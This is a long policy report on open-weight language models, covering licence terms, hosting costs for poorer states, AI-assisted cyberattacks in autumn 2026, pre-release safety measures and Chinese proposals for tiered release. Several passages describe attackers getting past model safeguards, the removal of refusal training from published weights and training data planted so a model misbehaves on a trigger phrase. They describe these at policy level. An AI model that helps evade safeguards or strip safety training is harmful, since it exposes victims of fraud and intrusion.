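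Smaller models avoid most of the expense. 爱范儿 points out that most people who ran DeepSeek's R1 at home in 2025 used one of the reduced versions DeepSeek released with it, some of which run on a single Mac mini. Moonshot released no such versions of K3. 爱范儿 calculates that holding the full model would take at least 25 of the best-equipped Mac minis, which would exchange data too slowly to run it well. Others may train smaller models on K3's answers, but a developer that wanted to help poorer users could do this itself at little extra cost. Small models are weaker at long programming tasks and difficult reasoning, but this matters less for a service that answers common questions about pregnancy.

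Subsidised hosting would help soonest. A donor with $1 million could pay for about 56 million answers from K3 at the list price, or rent sixteen H200s for 19 months. The safest form of subsidy would be a voucher that a ministry could spend with any host, so that no single company could raise the price or end the service. Subsidised hosting would not help a clinic without an internet connection, and the host would still receive the questions. A compulsory levy on commercial use could fund the subsidy, but the Cali Fund's record suggests that voluntary payments would not.

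Ministries can also combine a small model with a hosted one. If a small model on one card answered nine questions in ten and K3 answered the rest, the yearly cost in the example would fall from $99,000 to about $23,000, before staff. It is hard to decide which questions to send to K3, because a small model may not flag the ones it gets wrong. PROMPTS already does something similar when its model sends riskier questions to nurses. A ministry could start with a cautious rule and relax it as it learned where the small model fails.

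## The Llama and Kimi licences

A ministry can run Kimi K3 without asking Moonshot, but most companies that want to sell access to the model need an agreement first. These terms are set by the model's licence, which gives others legal permission to use it under certain conditions. Licences for published models range from a few lines that require only a credit to contracts that bar whole industries from using the model. Few of these restrictions would be a problem for a health ministry, but they matter more to a local company that wants to host models. Even the most permissive licence doesn't help a university rebuild a model whose training data is secret.

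### Meta's terms for Llama 4

Llama helped make open weights popular, and its licence started a long argument about what "open" means. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) gives anyone who accepts it a free, worldwide right to use, copy, alter and redistribute the models. Users accept it by clicking "I Accept" or by using a copy.

The best-known condition requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before Llama 4's release on 5 April 2025 to get a separate licence, which Meta can refuse for any reason. Because the count applies only at the release date, the clause lets Meta withhold Llama 4 from a handful of existing rivals but does not affect a start-up in Lagos, however large it grows.

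Meta also excludes people by location. Under its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, individuals and companies based in the European Union get no rights to Meta's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Both published Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal. People in the EU may still use products that others build with them. The exclusion doesn't affect recipient states elsewhere, but it shows that an owner can publish a model's weights online and still deny a whole region permission to use them.

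The same policy bans fraud, malware and other obvious harms, along with some uses a government might consider legitimate. It prohibits use in military work, in nuclear industries and in operating critical infrastructure, so an energy ministry may not use Llama 4 to run its power grid. It also bans the unlicensed practice of medicine, which a health ministry would have to consider before letting the model advise patients without a nurse involved.

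Products that contain Llama must display "Built with Llama", and if someone uses Llama to make another model and distributes it, the new model's name must begin with "Llama". AI Singapore therefore called one of its models Llama-SEA-LION. The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, so a team that trained its own Swahili model from scratch, partly on answers generated by Llama, would have to put Meta's brand at the start of the model's name.

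Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks a condition, and that person must then delete the files. It has no general right to end the licence of someone who complies, but the licence ends automatically for anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property. A Kenyan newspaper that sued Meta for training Llama on its archive would lose the right to use Llama on the day it filed the suit. This makes it harder for people in recipient states to claim a return on the text they supplied.

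### What Meta has released since

Meta's next model, Muse Spark, was closed when it launched in April 2026 (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a family of models meant for laptops. Fortune (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay the same day arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI.

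The version of Glimmer with 30 billion weights is released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that long predates language models, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The licence grants permanent permission for any purpose, without a size limit or a list of banned uses. Anyone who redistributes the model must pass on the licence, keep the existing notices and mark any files they changed. Users who sue claiming that the work infringes a patent lose the patent rights the licence gave them. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek chose for R1, is shorter and requires little more than a copyright notice.

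Meta's larger model came with more conditions. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) announced a model with 816 billion weights under Meta's own licence, with "limited commercial terms". *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main conditions. Products must display "Built with Muse", users must accept a use policy, and companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate licence. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, which makes it legally unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on them. The licence allows research and applications inside an organization.

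Meta thus applied its freest terms to a model for laptops and kept conditions on a larger one that a cloud company could sell at a profit. This suits poorer users fairly well, since they are more likely to be able to run the smaller model.

### How Kimi's terms tightened

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Even this short clause was hard to interpret. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked whether it covered someone who used Kimi only to clean training data for another model. The K3 licence keeps the wording that prompted the question.

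Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that K3's licence also goes further, with a new rule for "Model as a Service" businesses, which give customers direct access to a model, for example through an API. If such a business and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. The technology newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Meta's limit for Muse Spark Open is twelve times as high, at $20 million a month.

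The rule counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. A national telecoms operator in East Africa that wanted to offer K3 to local hospitals would almost certainly need Moonshot's consent, even if it expected to earn only $50,000 from the service. Moonshot could set a price or refuse. Willison counted seven hosts already competing to serve K3 on OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, but most charged exactly what Moonshot charges. The matching prices may reflect similar costs or the terms of the hosts' agreements, which are private.

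In other respects K3's licence is more generous than Llama's. It requires users to obey applicable laws but sets no other limits on what they use the model for, and it has no clause that lets Moonshot AI order anyone to delete a copy. Use inside an organization is exempt from the rules on hosting and naming. The licence doesn't oblige Moonshot to offer the same terms for later models, such as K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

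### What open source requires

Moonshot describes K3 as "open weight" and avoids "open source", which Willison counts to its credit. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. People must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer has to provide:

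- the weights
- the complete code used to train and run the system
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

The developer doesn't have to publish all the data, but it must list the public and purchasable datasets and where to get them, and describe in detail whatever it cannot share. Some critics think this is too lenient, because nobody can fully reproduce a model without its data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It would exclude models trained on medical records, for instance, and much Indigenous knowledge has protections that conflict with free sharing. This objection matters for benefit-sharing, because a rule that forced communities to give away their recordings would repeat the grievance over genetic data.

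When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. This was a trial of the definition and does not certify any model. Those that passed are research models, mostly from non-profit groups, and are far less capable than K3. Llama 4 and K3 fail the same test on their licence terms alone. Muse Glimmer's licence would pass, but Meta trained the model from the larger Muse model, whose data Meta describes only in general terms.

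BLOOM, a multilingual model from an international research project, would probably meet this definition of open source if its developers changed its licence, which bans a list of harmful uses. The definition requires the freedom to use a system for any purpose, so a developer can't forbid weapons work in its licence and still call the system open source. People who want open-source AI for poorer countries and also want safety conditions on its use have to give up one or the other, or set those conditions outside the licence.

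Switzerland's Apertus shows how much a developer can publish. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it under Apache 2.0 in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of public text in more than 1,000 languages, leaving out websites that had opted out of AI training. They also published the training code, the scripts that rebuild the dataset and intermediate versions of the model. Apertus probably meets the definition. It is weaker than the best open-weight models, so users who choose it accept lower performance in exchange for knowing how it was made.

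### A ministry, a start-up and a university

The table applies four sets of terms to three users outside the EU.

| Model | Health ministry | Start-up that grows large | University that wants to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | May run and fine-tune it within the use policy | Needs no new licence as it grows, but must display the Llama name | Lacks the training data |
| Kimi K3 | May run and fine-tune it for any lawful purpose | Must display the Kimi name once very large, and needs an agreement to sell API access | Lacks the training data |
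| Muse Glimmer | May run and fine-tune it for any purpose | Has no new duties as it grows | Lacks the training data |
| Apertus | May run and fine-tune it for any purpose | Has no new duties as it grows | Has the data recipe and code, but needs the chips |

The ministry does well under all four. It can adapt Llama 4 to a local language, because Meta officially supports only 12 languages but allows fine-tuning for others. A free K3 helpline for pregnant women would not be a "Model as a Service" business, since the women would use a finished product and have no control over the model behind it. However, the ministry cannot find out which medical texts the model learned from unless it chooses Apertus.

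The start-up's position depends on what it sells. Suppose a Nairobi firm earns $18 million a year from accounting software with K3 built in, which requires no agreement with Moonshot. If it also runs K3 on its own servers and sells API access to other Kenyan developers for $3 million, its revenue reaches $21 million and it needs Moonshot's agreement for both products. It could avoid this by passing its customers' requests to a host that has already signed, but it would then be reselling that host's service. Moonshot's terms are thus hardest on the companies that might keep more of the hosting revenue in a poorer country.

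The licence matters little to the university, because permission to modify a model gives nobody a right to see how its developer made it. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta a score of zero on whether it names Llama 4's main public datasets. Meta discloses only that it trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens from a mix of sources, including public Instagram and Facebook posts. Meta gave a similar description in the space for listing large public datasets on its disclosure form for Muse Spark, which the AI Accountability Lab (2026) has posted.

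### Who has to obey a licence

Withdrawing a licence changes only the user's legal position. Downloaded files keep working, unlike the hosted models that Anthropic's customers lost in June 2026. A health ministry would probably stop using the model anyway, because its lawyers, auditors and foreign donors would insist. A fraudster would keep using it, so the licence conditions most restrict people who were unlikely to do harm.

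The best-known test of Llama's licence involved the Chinese military. In late 2024, press reports described a tool that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built on an early version of Llama, although Meta's terms banned military use. Meta called any such use unauthorized. A few days later, it announced an exception to the ban for American defence agencies and their contractors. *Beyond the Binary* treats the Chinese case as evidence that licence terms are often hard to enforce.

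To enforce a term abroad, an owner first has to discover the breach, which is unlikely if the model runs on a private network. It then needs a legal claim. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright protects weights and expects courts to settle the question. If copyright doesn't protect them, the owner has to rely on contract, which is weaker against someone who got a copy from a third party and never agreed to the licence. Llama's licence sends disputes to the courts of California, and another country's courts might decline to enforce their judgment. A foreign army could also claim state immunity. Even if the owner won completely, the other side would only promise to delete the files, and nobody could check that it had.

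Enforcement is often weak domestically too. Lambert finds that almost nobody follows the naming rules, says Muse's licence is unproven in court, and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

Moonshot's hosting rule is much easier to enforce, because a cloud company has to advertise a model to sell it. Moonshot can see who offers K3, and most of those companies have assets and a reputation to protect. The rule is an exception to the critics' premise that published weights carry no enforceable conditions, though so far a purely commercial one.

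K3's public licence doesn't require hosts to check their customers, keep logs or report misuse, but a separate agreement with each big host could. Because K3 is too large for most people to run themselves, most users would then face conditions much like those of a closed model, though anyone with sixteen suitable chips could still avoid them. The same approach wouldn't work for a small model like Glimmer, because its users don't need a host.

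### Whether most users need more than the weights

Supporters of open-weight release can fairly answer complaints about secret data by saying that most people only want to run and fine-tune a model. SEA-LION, Sunflower and the Kenyan helpline all started from weights whose owners had not published the full training data. Even the Open Source Initiative accepts that researchers don't necessarily use the original data when they modify a trained model.

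Cost supports the reply. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, retraining the larger Apertus model would take

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, this would take about 4.4 million chip-hours, or $13 million at the $3 an hour assumed for SEA-LION. The version with 8 billion weights would cost about $1.5 million. Adapting an existing model, as Sunbird AI did for Sunflower, costs a tiny fraction of that. Very few universities in recipient states could afford to use the freedom to retrain, even if they had every file.

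Auditing is a better reason to want the data. With the weights alone, a ministry can test how a model behaves and look for patterns inside it. But it cannot reliably tell whether the model scored well on a medical exam because the questions were in its training text, whether that text included citizens' private messages, or whether someone planted examples that make the model misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Although 15 trillion tokens are too many for anyone to read, a university can search them, and its findings would help every ministry that uses the model.

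The data and code also matter if the supply of new models stops. A group of countries with the full training recipe could improve the data, add their own languages and train a successor instead of fine-tuning an ageing model. Split among ten governments, the $13 million comes to $1.3 million each, excluding staff and failed runs. Their model would still be well behind the frontier, and most governments would do better in the short run with K3 or Glimmer. However, calling those models open source wrongly suggests to recipient states that they could rebuild them.

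## The rise in AI-assisted attacks and states with weak institutions

Licences do not restrain criminals or foreign spies, and in autumn 2026 both used AI agents to break into ministries, banks and companies on several continents. Some attackers used open-weight models, and others used hosted models from American companies. The best counts come from rich countries, and nobody has yet measured how many of the attacks depended on published weights. But a state cannot avoid these attacks by declining to use AI, and a state that has few investigators and is slow to repair its systems will usually lose more from each one.

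### What agencies reported in autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It explained that hacking frameworks had become widely available, along with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These frameworks are programs that direct an AI model through an attack, run what the model suggests and report the result back to it. The resellers sell unauthorized access to hosted models.

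The title of the NCSC's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, suggests that the attackers were using old flaws. The NCSC found that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but they worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. The tools were also noisy, so a defender who was watching could easily detect them.

The evidence was thinner only three weeks earlier. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was uncovering far more software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching increase in the number attackers exploited.

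Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (fewer than 7 a day). AI may have played a part in many of these breaches, but the count covers all unauthorized access, and a single break-in at a shared supplier can produce many reports.

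The American warnings centre on ARTEX, a free framework released in July 2026 to help security teams test their own systems. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints a November alert in which the FBI reports malicious use since at least August. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against several targets at once, and that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. On 5 December it extended the warning to all tools of this kind. Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026) reports that the attackers chain small configuration mistakes until they control a system.

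The December warning describes the campaigns as global but gives little idea of their scale. The FBI did not identify the attackers or announce any arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that the bureau gave no count of incidents, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

ARTEX also shows how little a publisher can do to stop a tool from spreading after release. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, and 7,596 of them (90 per cent) first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers. ARTEX is ordinary software, not a model, but copies of model weights can spread in the same way.

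### Which attacks involved open models

ARTEX works with any model its user connects to it, open or closed, so an ARTEX attack does not necessarily involve an open-weight model. The clearest link between attacks and open-weight models comes from the security engineer Julien Vehent, whose *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (2026) finds that the campaigns up to October relied on mid-tier open-weight models. The campaigns included break-ins at seven South Korean financial institutions, and the FBI estimates that the attackers took the data of about 67,000 people in South Korea. Vehent points out that a developer cannot stop an attacker by closing an account if the attacker runs the model privately.

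Reports that attackers used DeepSeek are weaker evidence about the risks of open-weight release than they look. DeepSeek sells hosted access as well as publishing its weights, so the attackers may have used a service that the company could cut off. This caveat applies to Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), which describes attacks on Asian organizations, and to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), which reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI.

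Other attackers preferred closed models. The security company CrowdStrike examined four groups active between May and August and found that they mostly used versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models, according to Bot Mutiny's October article *CrowdStrike* (2026). All four got past the models' safeguards. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* describes a group called CyberCartel that combined models from Anthropic, SpaceX and Moonshot.

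According to Bot Mutiny's November article *CrowdStrike* (2026), another large campaign used ARTEX with DeepSeek to target more than 200 organizations. CrowdStrike attributes the campaign to Vapor Panda, a group it links to China.

| Episode | Models | Link to published weights |
|---|---|---|
| British incidents since September | Open models or illicitly resold access | Part of the total, share unknown |
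| Japanese breach reports in October | AI suspected in many | Not established |
| South Korean financial firms | Mid-tier open-weight models, according to Vehent | Direct |
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek | Direct only if the group used downloaded weights |
| Four groups, May to August | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | Partial |
| CyberCartel | Anthropic, SpaceX and Moonshot | Partial at most |

This sample probably over-represents careless attackers. CrowdStrike could study the four groups because they had left their AI infrastructure open on the web, and Vapor Panda intermittently exposed its tools and transcripts. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on a well-protected private server leaves much less to find. Open models may also be under-represented in the evidence, because an AI company can detect and report misuse of a model it hosts.

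The timing doesn't identify the cause either. ARTEX came out in July, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and Anthropic's Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Any of them could have contributed to a rise in attacks from September.

### How much is known about poorer states

The best evidence from outside rich countries comes from Latin America. CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and a probable intrusion at a third. It also found that Vapor Panda had broken into an interior ministry in the Middle East. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that telecoms companies in the Philippines were also targeted, but notes that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine organizations, so most of the 200 are known only to have been targeted. The four earlier groups hit healthcare organizations in Argentina and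 government bodies in Brazil and Colombia, and CyberCartel went after more than 400 financial targets in the region.

Nearly all of this information comes from security companies, which sell protection against such attacks, not from the governments concerned. Bot Mutiny notes that no government or victim had publicly confirmed the Vapor Panda findings in the reports it summarizes.

Africa is harder to assess. INTERPOL's *Africa Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2025* draws on a survey of its African member countries and predates the autumn attacks. Only 30 per cent of the countries surveyed had a system for reporting incidents, 29 per cent had a repository for digital evidence, and 19 per cent had a database of cyber threats. A country without a reporting system could suffer an increase like Japan's without recording it, so the lack of reports from such countries is poor evidence that attacks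 did not increase there.

### Fraud and fabricated images

AI also helps criminals commit fraud and extortion without breaking into a computer. A language model can write a convincing fake bank message in the victim's own language, and other models can imitate a relative's voice or put a real person's face on a sexual image. INTERPOL found that 60 per cent of the African countries surveyed had seen an increase in reports of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images, whether real or made with AI. The figure does not separate real images from AI-made ones or show how many of the AI-made images came from open models.

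Open-weight models have a clearer role in some of the worst abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported in 2023 that offenders were using downloadable image models offline, where no company could detect them. Open release also makes fabricated content harder to trace. A company that hosts a model can add a hidden marker to every image it produces, but nobody can enforce such labelling once people run the model themselves, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI, acknowledges.

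Hosted models cause this harm too, but a government can put pressure on the company that runs them. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualized images of real women and children. Pressure from several governments led xAI to restrict the feature. Blocking a website doesn't stop someone from using an image model that is already on their laptop.

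Adapting models to local languages may add to the problem. Poor grammar used to give away many foreign scams, and a fraudster who wanted to target speakers of Acholi or Khmer had to find someone who could write the language. A model that helps a nurse answer patients in those languages can also help the fraudster. It isn't clear how often this happens, because victims seldom know which model wrote a message.

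### Why the same model does unequal harm

An attacker in another country can download a model and use it against a government's tax authority, even if that government refuses to buy AI services and keeps them out of its own offices. Neither the developer who publishes the weights nor the attacker needs that government's permission.

Poorer places were once hardly worth attacking, and automation also removes that protection. Suppose that breaking into a rural clinic costs $2,000 in a skilled person's time and has a 10 per cent chance of yielding $5,000. The expected return is $500, so a rational criminal leaves the clinic alone. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $20, the clinic becomes a profitable target.

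What happens next depends on institutions. If a release leads to *n* extra attempts on a country, a share *p* of them succeed, each success costs *L*, and the victims recover a share *r* through refunds, insurance or the courts, the added loss is

*n* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*).

Take 1,000 extra attempts on each of two countries, with $10,000 lost in each success. In the country with strong institutions, 1 per cent of attempts succeed and victims recover half their losses, so the added loss is $50,000. In the other country, 4 per cent succeed and victims recover a tenth, so it is $360,000. These numbers are invented, but each part of the difference has a real cause:

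- **Detection.** The current tools are noisy, which helps only if somebody is monitoring the network.
- **Repair.** The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, noted that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Each fix also tells attackers where to look, and a ministry with two technicians will install it late.
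- **Prosecution.** Attackers are often abroad, and most of the African countries that INTERPOL surveyed had nowhere to keep digital evidence.
- **Compensation.** A customer whose bank refunds stolen money loses an afternoon. Someone without that protection may lose a year's savings.

Rich countries can still lose more in total because there is more to steal from them. If the stronger country faced ten times as many extra attempts, it would lose $500,000. But it could afford that more easily, and it probably has more of the companies that profit from AI.

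*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts much of this reasoning. It treats a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm as one of four factors in deciding whether a release is acceptable, and concludes that the same model can be safe enough for one society and too dangerous for another. But a developer can't publish weights only to resilient societies. If it releases any model whose harms Singapore could absorb, it exposes Malawi to more harm than Malawi can handle. A limit low enough to protect Malawi may rule out nearly all capable models, which would also deny them to Malawi's own hospitals and programmers. The framework recommends a holistic judgment, which leaves the developer to decide which society's resilience to use as the standard.

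Requiring consent from every exposed state would not work, because any one of them could block a model that most of the others wanted. A developer could still owe those states something less than a veto, such as early warning of what a model can do, help with repairs, or a say in the tests used to decide whether to release it. Closed models also expose people who didn't consent, including the victims of the groups that used Claude, but those victims' governments can ask Anthropic to shut the attackers out.

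### What a developer can do before release

A developer that publishes weights has to do most of its safety work before release. Refusal training and separate filters stop casual misuse and help honest organizations prevent accidents, but they do not last once the weights are public, because one competent person can remove them and post the altered model for everyone else.

Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to undo and to make models forget dangerous knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that others have broken the leading methods with little effort. A newer approach confines certain abilities to a part of the model that the developer leaves out of the published version, but so far researchers have shown this only at small scale.

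The most durable method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Fine-tuning can restore a model's suppressed ability more easily than it can teach the model a new one. In the studies the framework cites, models trained on filtered data resisted later tampering far better than models patched after training, and performed as well on unrelated tasks.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 as a successor to K3. It published the weights on 4 November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the filtering reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. K3 had scored 33 per cent, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the increase between the two models.

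The result looks better in terms of the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent. How much that helps a defender depends on why the model fails. If failures are random, the attacker can try again, and a model that succeeds 81 per cent of the time will succeed at least once in two independent attempts 96 per cent of the time. If the model fails because it lacks some knowledge, trying again will not help.

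Even then, filtering training data gives limited protection, because users can still give the model the missing information to read. Filtering is also hard to apply to cyberattacks, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing and repairing programs, which is what most customers want from a coding model. A developer can remove texts about attacks, but it can hardly remove all the texts that teach programming. Filtering may work better for biological weapons, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialized, although researchers cannot yet reliably tell which texts produce which abilities.

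Filtering that makes a model less useful to attackers may also make it less useful to security teams looking for holes in their own networks. Developers can partly make up for this by giving defenders the model first. In August 2026, Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Early access is most useful to organizations that fix flaws quickly, so countries with the weakest institutions would gain the least unless someone helped them install the fixes.

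### Whether keeping weights private would help

Supporters of open release can point to evidence from 2026 that attackers misuse closed models too. The four groups that CrowdStrike studied relied mainly on Claude, despite its safeguards and Anthropic's monitoring. This shows that hosting a model doesn't make it safe, but not that releasing its weights adds no risk. Unlike a developer that has released a model's weights, a company that hosts the model can still cut off attackers, including those who gained access through illicit resellers, and search its records for other victims.

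The contrast is weaker for very large models. Few criminals own the sixteen chips that Kimi K3 needs, so many would have to rent computing power or use a commercial host, and the provider could cut them off. Developers and hosts have less control over smaller models, and Vehent's evidence suggests that mid-tier models were good enough for this autumn's attacks.

Another reply is that local defenders need capable tools they can use without sending source code abroad. The NCSC's findings partly support this, because an AI agent that finds a forgotten password or an unprotected connection in minutes can do so for the system's owner as well as for an attacker. But David Chismon, the agency's technology chief for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC also says that ordinary good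 practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Many weak institutions may therefore need technicians and working backups more urgently than a better model.

They may also lack the means to run one. An essay from the American think tank Brookings on open-access AI and safety research in Africa cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for AI competitions. Only 1 per cent had graphics chips on their own premises and 4 per cent paid for them through a cloud service. The rest used ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits. Sub-Saharan countries also average 87 power cuts a year. An attacker can rent chips wherever they are cheapest, but a defender who wants to keep sensitive data in the country needs chips and reliable electricity there.

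The essay argues that open models cannot by themselves give African countries a meaningful part in AI safety, though it does not conclude that Africa would be better off without them. It recommends shared research networks, benefit-sharing commitments and negotiated access to models. The concern it raises about American licences for exporting weights is out of date, because the US government has withdrawn the rule requiring them. One of its suggestions fits the problem of local-language fraud well. Developers test their models mostly in English, so African researchers could specialize in finding dangerous behaviour in other languages and offer that expertise in return for access.

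Gomes makes the broadest case against restriction in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), which compares three policies. Gomes argues that restriction alone can reduce safety by driving users to unsupervised tools and providers, and that combining it with a legitimate alternative, such as subsidized access to a monitored cloud service, keeps more people where auditors can see them. Gomes prefers the third policy, which leaves weights open and builds checks into the chips that run them.

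The paper's evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but shows less clearly that evasion makes everyone less safe. The paper cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The smuggling case concerns hardware, and the survey concerns office workers, who mostly wanted help with their jobs and might well have used a good approved tool if offered one.

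Criminals, by contrast, avoid supervision whatever the policy is. Restricting a new model would not make their use any less supervised, but it could leave them with a weaker model as long as no equally capable one is public. Gomes's argument is therefore strongest for hospitals, schools and small firms that would lose a useful model, and weakest for the most dangerous new abilities. Checks built into chips might help in both cases, but they would not cover the many chips already in use. They could also disadvantage poorer users if rules favoured new hardware over the older machines they can afford.

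### Measuring the added risk of a release

The risk from releasing an open model is best measured as the difference between the harm with the release and the harm without it. Counting all attacks that involved the model would overstate the risk, since many of the attackers would have used something else. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends comparing each model with existing tools, open and closed, but notes that most evaluations still don't do this systematically.

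Better incident records would be a start. For each attack, investigators would need to record:

- the model and version
- whether the attacker ran a private copy, used a commercial host or bought resold access
- what the attacker had used before
- how far the attack got, and how long the victim took to notice and recover
- the victim's country and type of organization.

Records of this kind would show whether attackers switch to a new model when its weights are released, and whether they succeed more often afterwards. Rich donors would probably have to pay to collect these records in countries that have no reporting system.

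Developers could also run controlled trials before release. Suppose skilled testers, free to alter the model as an attacker would, try to break into 100 practice networks built like those of a small ministry. They get into 40 with the best model already available and 55 with the new one, so the new model adds 15 break-ins. Developers should then repeat the trial with the defenders using the new model too. If break-ins fall to 35, releasing the model makes these networks safer than they were before.

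That result would hold only for ministries able to run the model. A ministry without the chips or staff to do so would face the stronger attackers with its old defences, so its figure would rise from 40 to 55 while its better-equipped neighbour's fell from 40 to 35. Averaging the two figures would hide the effect that matters most for benefit-sharing, so developers should report results separately for well-equipped and poorly equipped defenders.

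The comparison also has to account for when a rival would have published an equally capable model. If that would have happened six months later, the release is responsible for about six months of extra break-ins. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one published, each can report a small increase while the total keeps growing. A second comparison, with a fixed model from several years earlier, would show that growth.

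## China's tiered proposals and open release below a threshold

Governments could try to combine open release with bargaining. Developers would publish models up to an agreed threshold of danger and withhold more dangerous ones. Recipient states would get most models for free, and suppliers could still trade access to the rest. Chinese scholars, Anthropic and several Western researchers have proposed rules of this kind. China's draft export controls of October 2026 go part of the way, though they make it easier to publish a very large model than to sell a private copy of one. The main weakness of such schemes is that open models reach each level of ability only months after closed ones. Access to models above the threshold is therefore worth little in a negotiation unless the leading open-weight developers also withhold theirs.

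### What is law in China and what is only proposed

Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a three-tier scheme for open AI release in May 2026, at a roundtable organized by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. As Cheung and Wang describe it, developers of basic, general-purpose models would file information with a regulator. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face substantive export controls. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay unpublished or be open only within a strictly controlled scope.

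Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. The list would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. The rule on weaknesses is very broad, because any good programming model can find them. Applied literally, it would probably have prevented the release of Kimi K3's weights.

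In July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained the idea of tiers to a general audience, which suggests that officials are at least comfortable with it. But China's legislature has not published an official draft of a general AI law, though its work plans for 2025 and 2026 included the subject, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

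Quartz (2026) summarizes a July Reuters report, based on three people with knowledge of the talks, that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed whether to restrict foreign access to China's strongest models, both open and closed, including some not yet released. There was no timetable, and the ministry might not adopt any restrictions.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on open release |
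|---|---|---|
| Chen's three tiers | Scholar's proposal | Filing, security review or no release, depending on the tier |
| Huang's list | Scholar's proposal | Ban on publishing models with the listed dangers |
| Ministry talks | Reported in July | Possible limits on the strongest models |
| New entries in the export catalogue | Draft, open for comment until 15 November | Automatic licence for new releases, no control on past ones |
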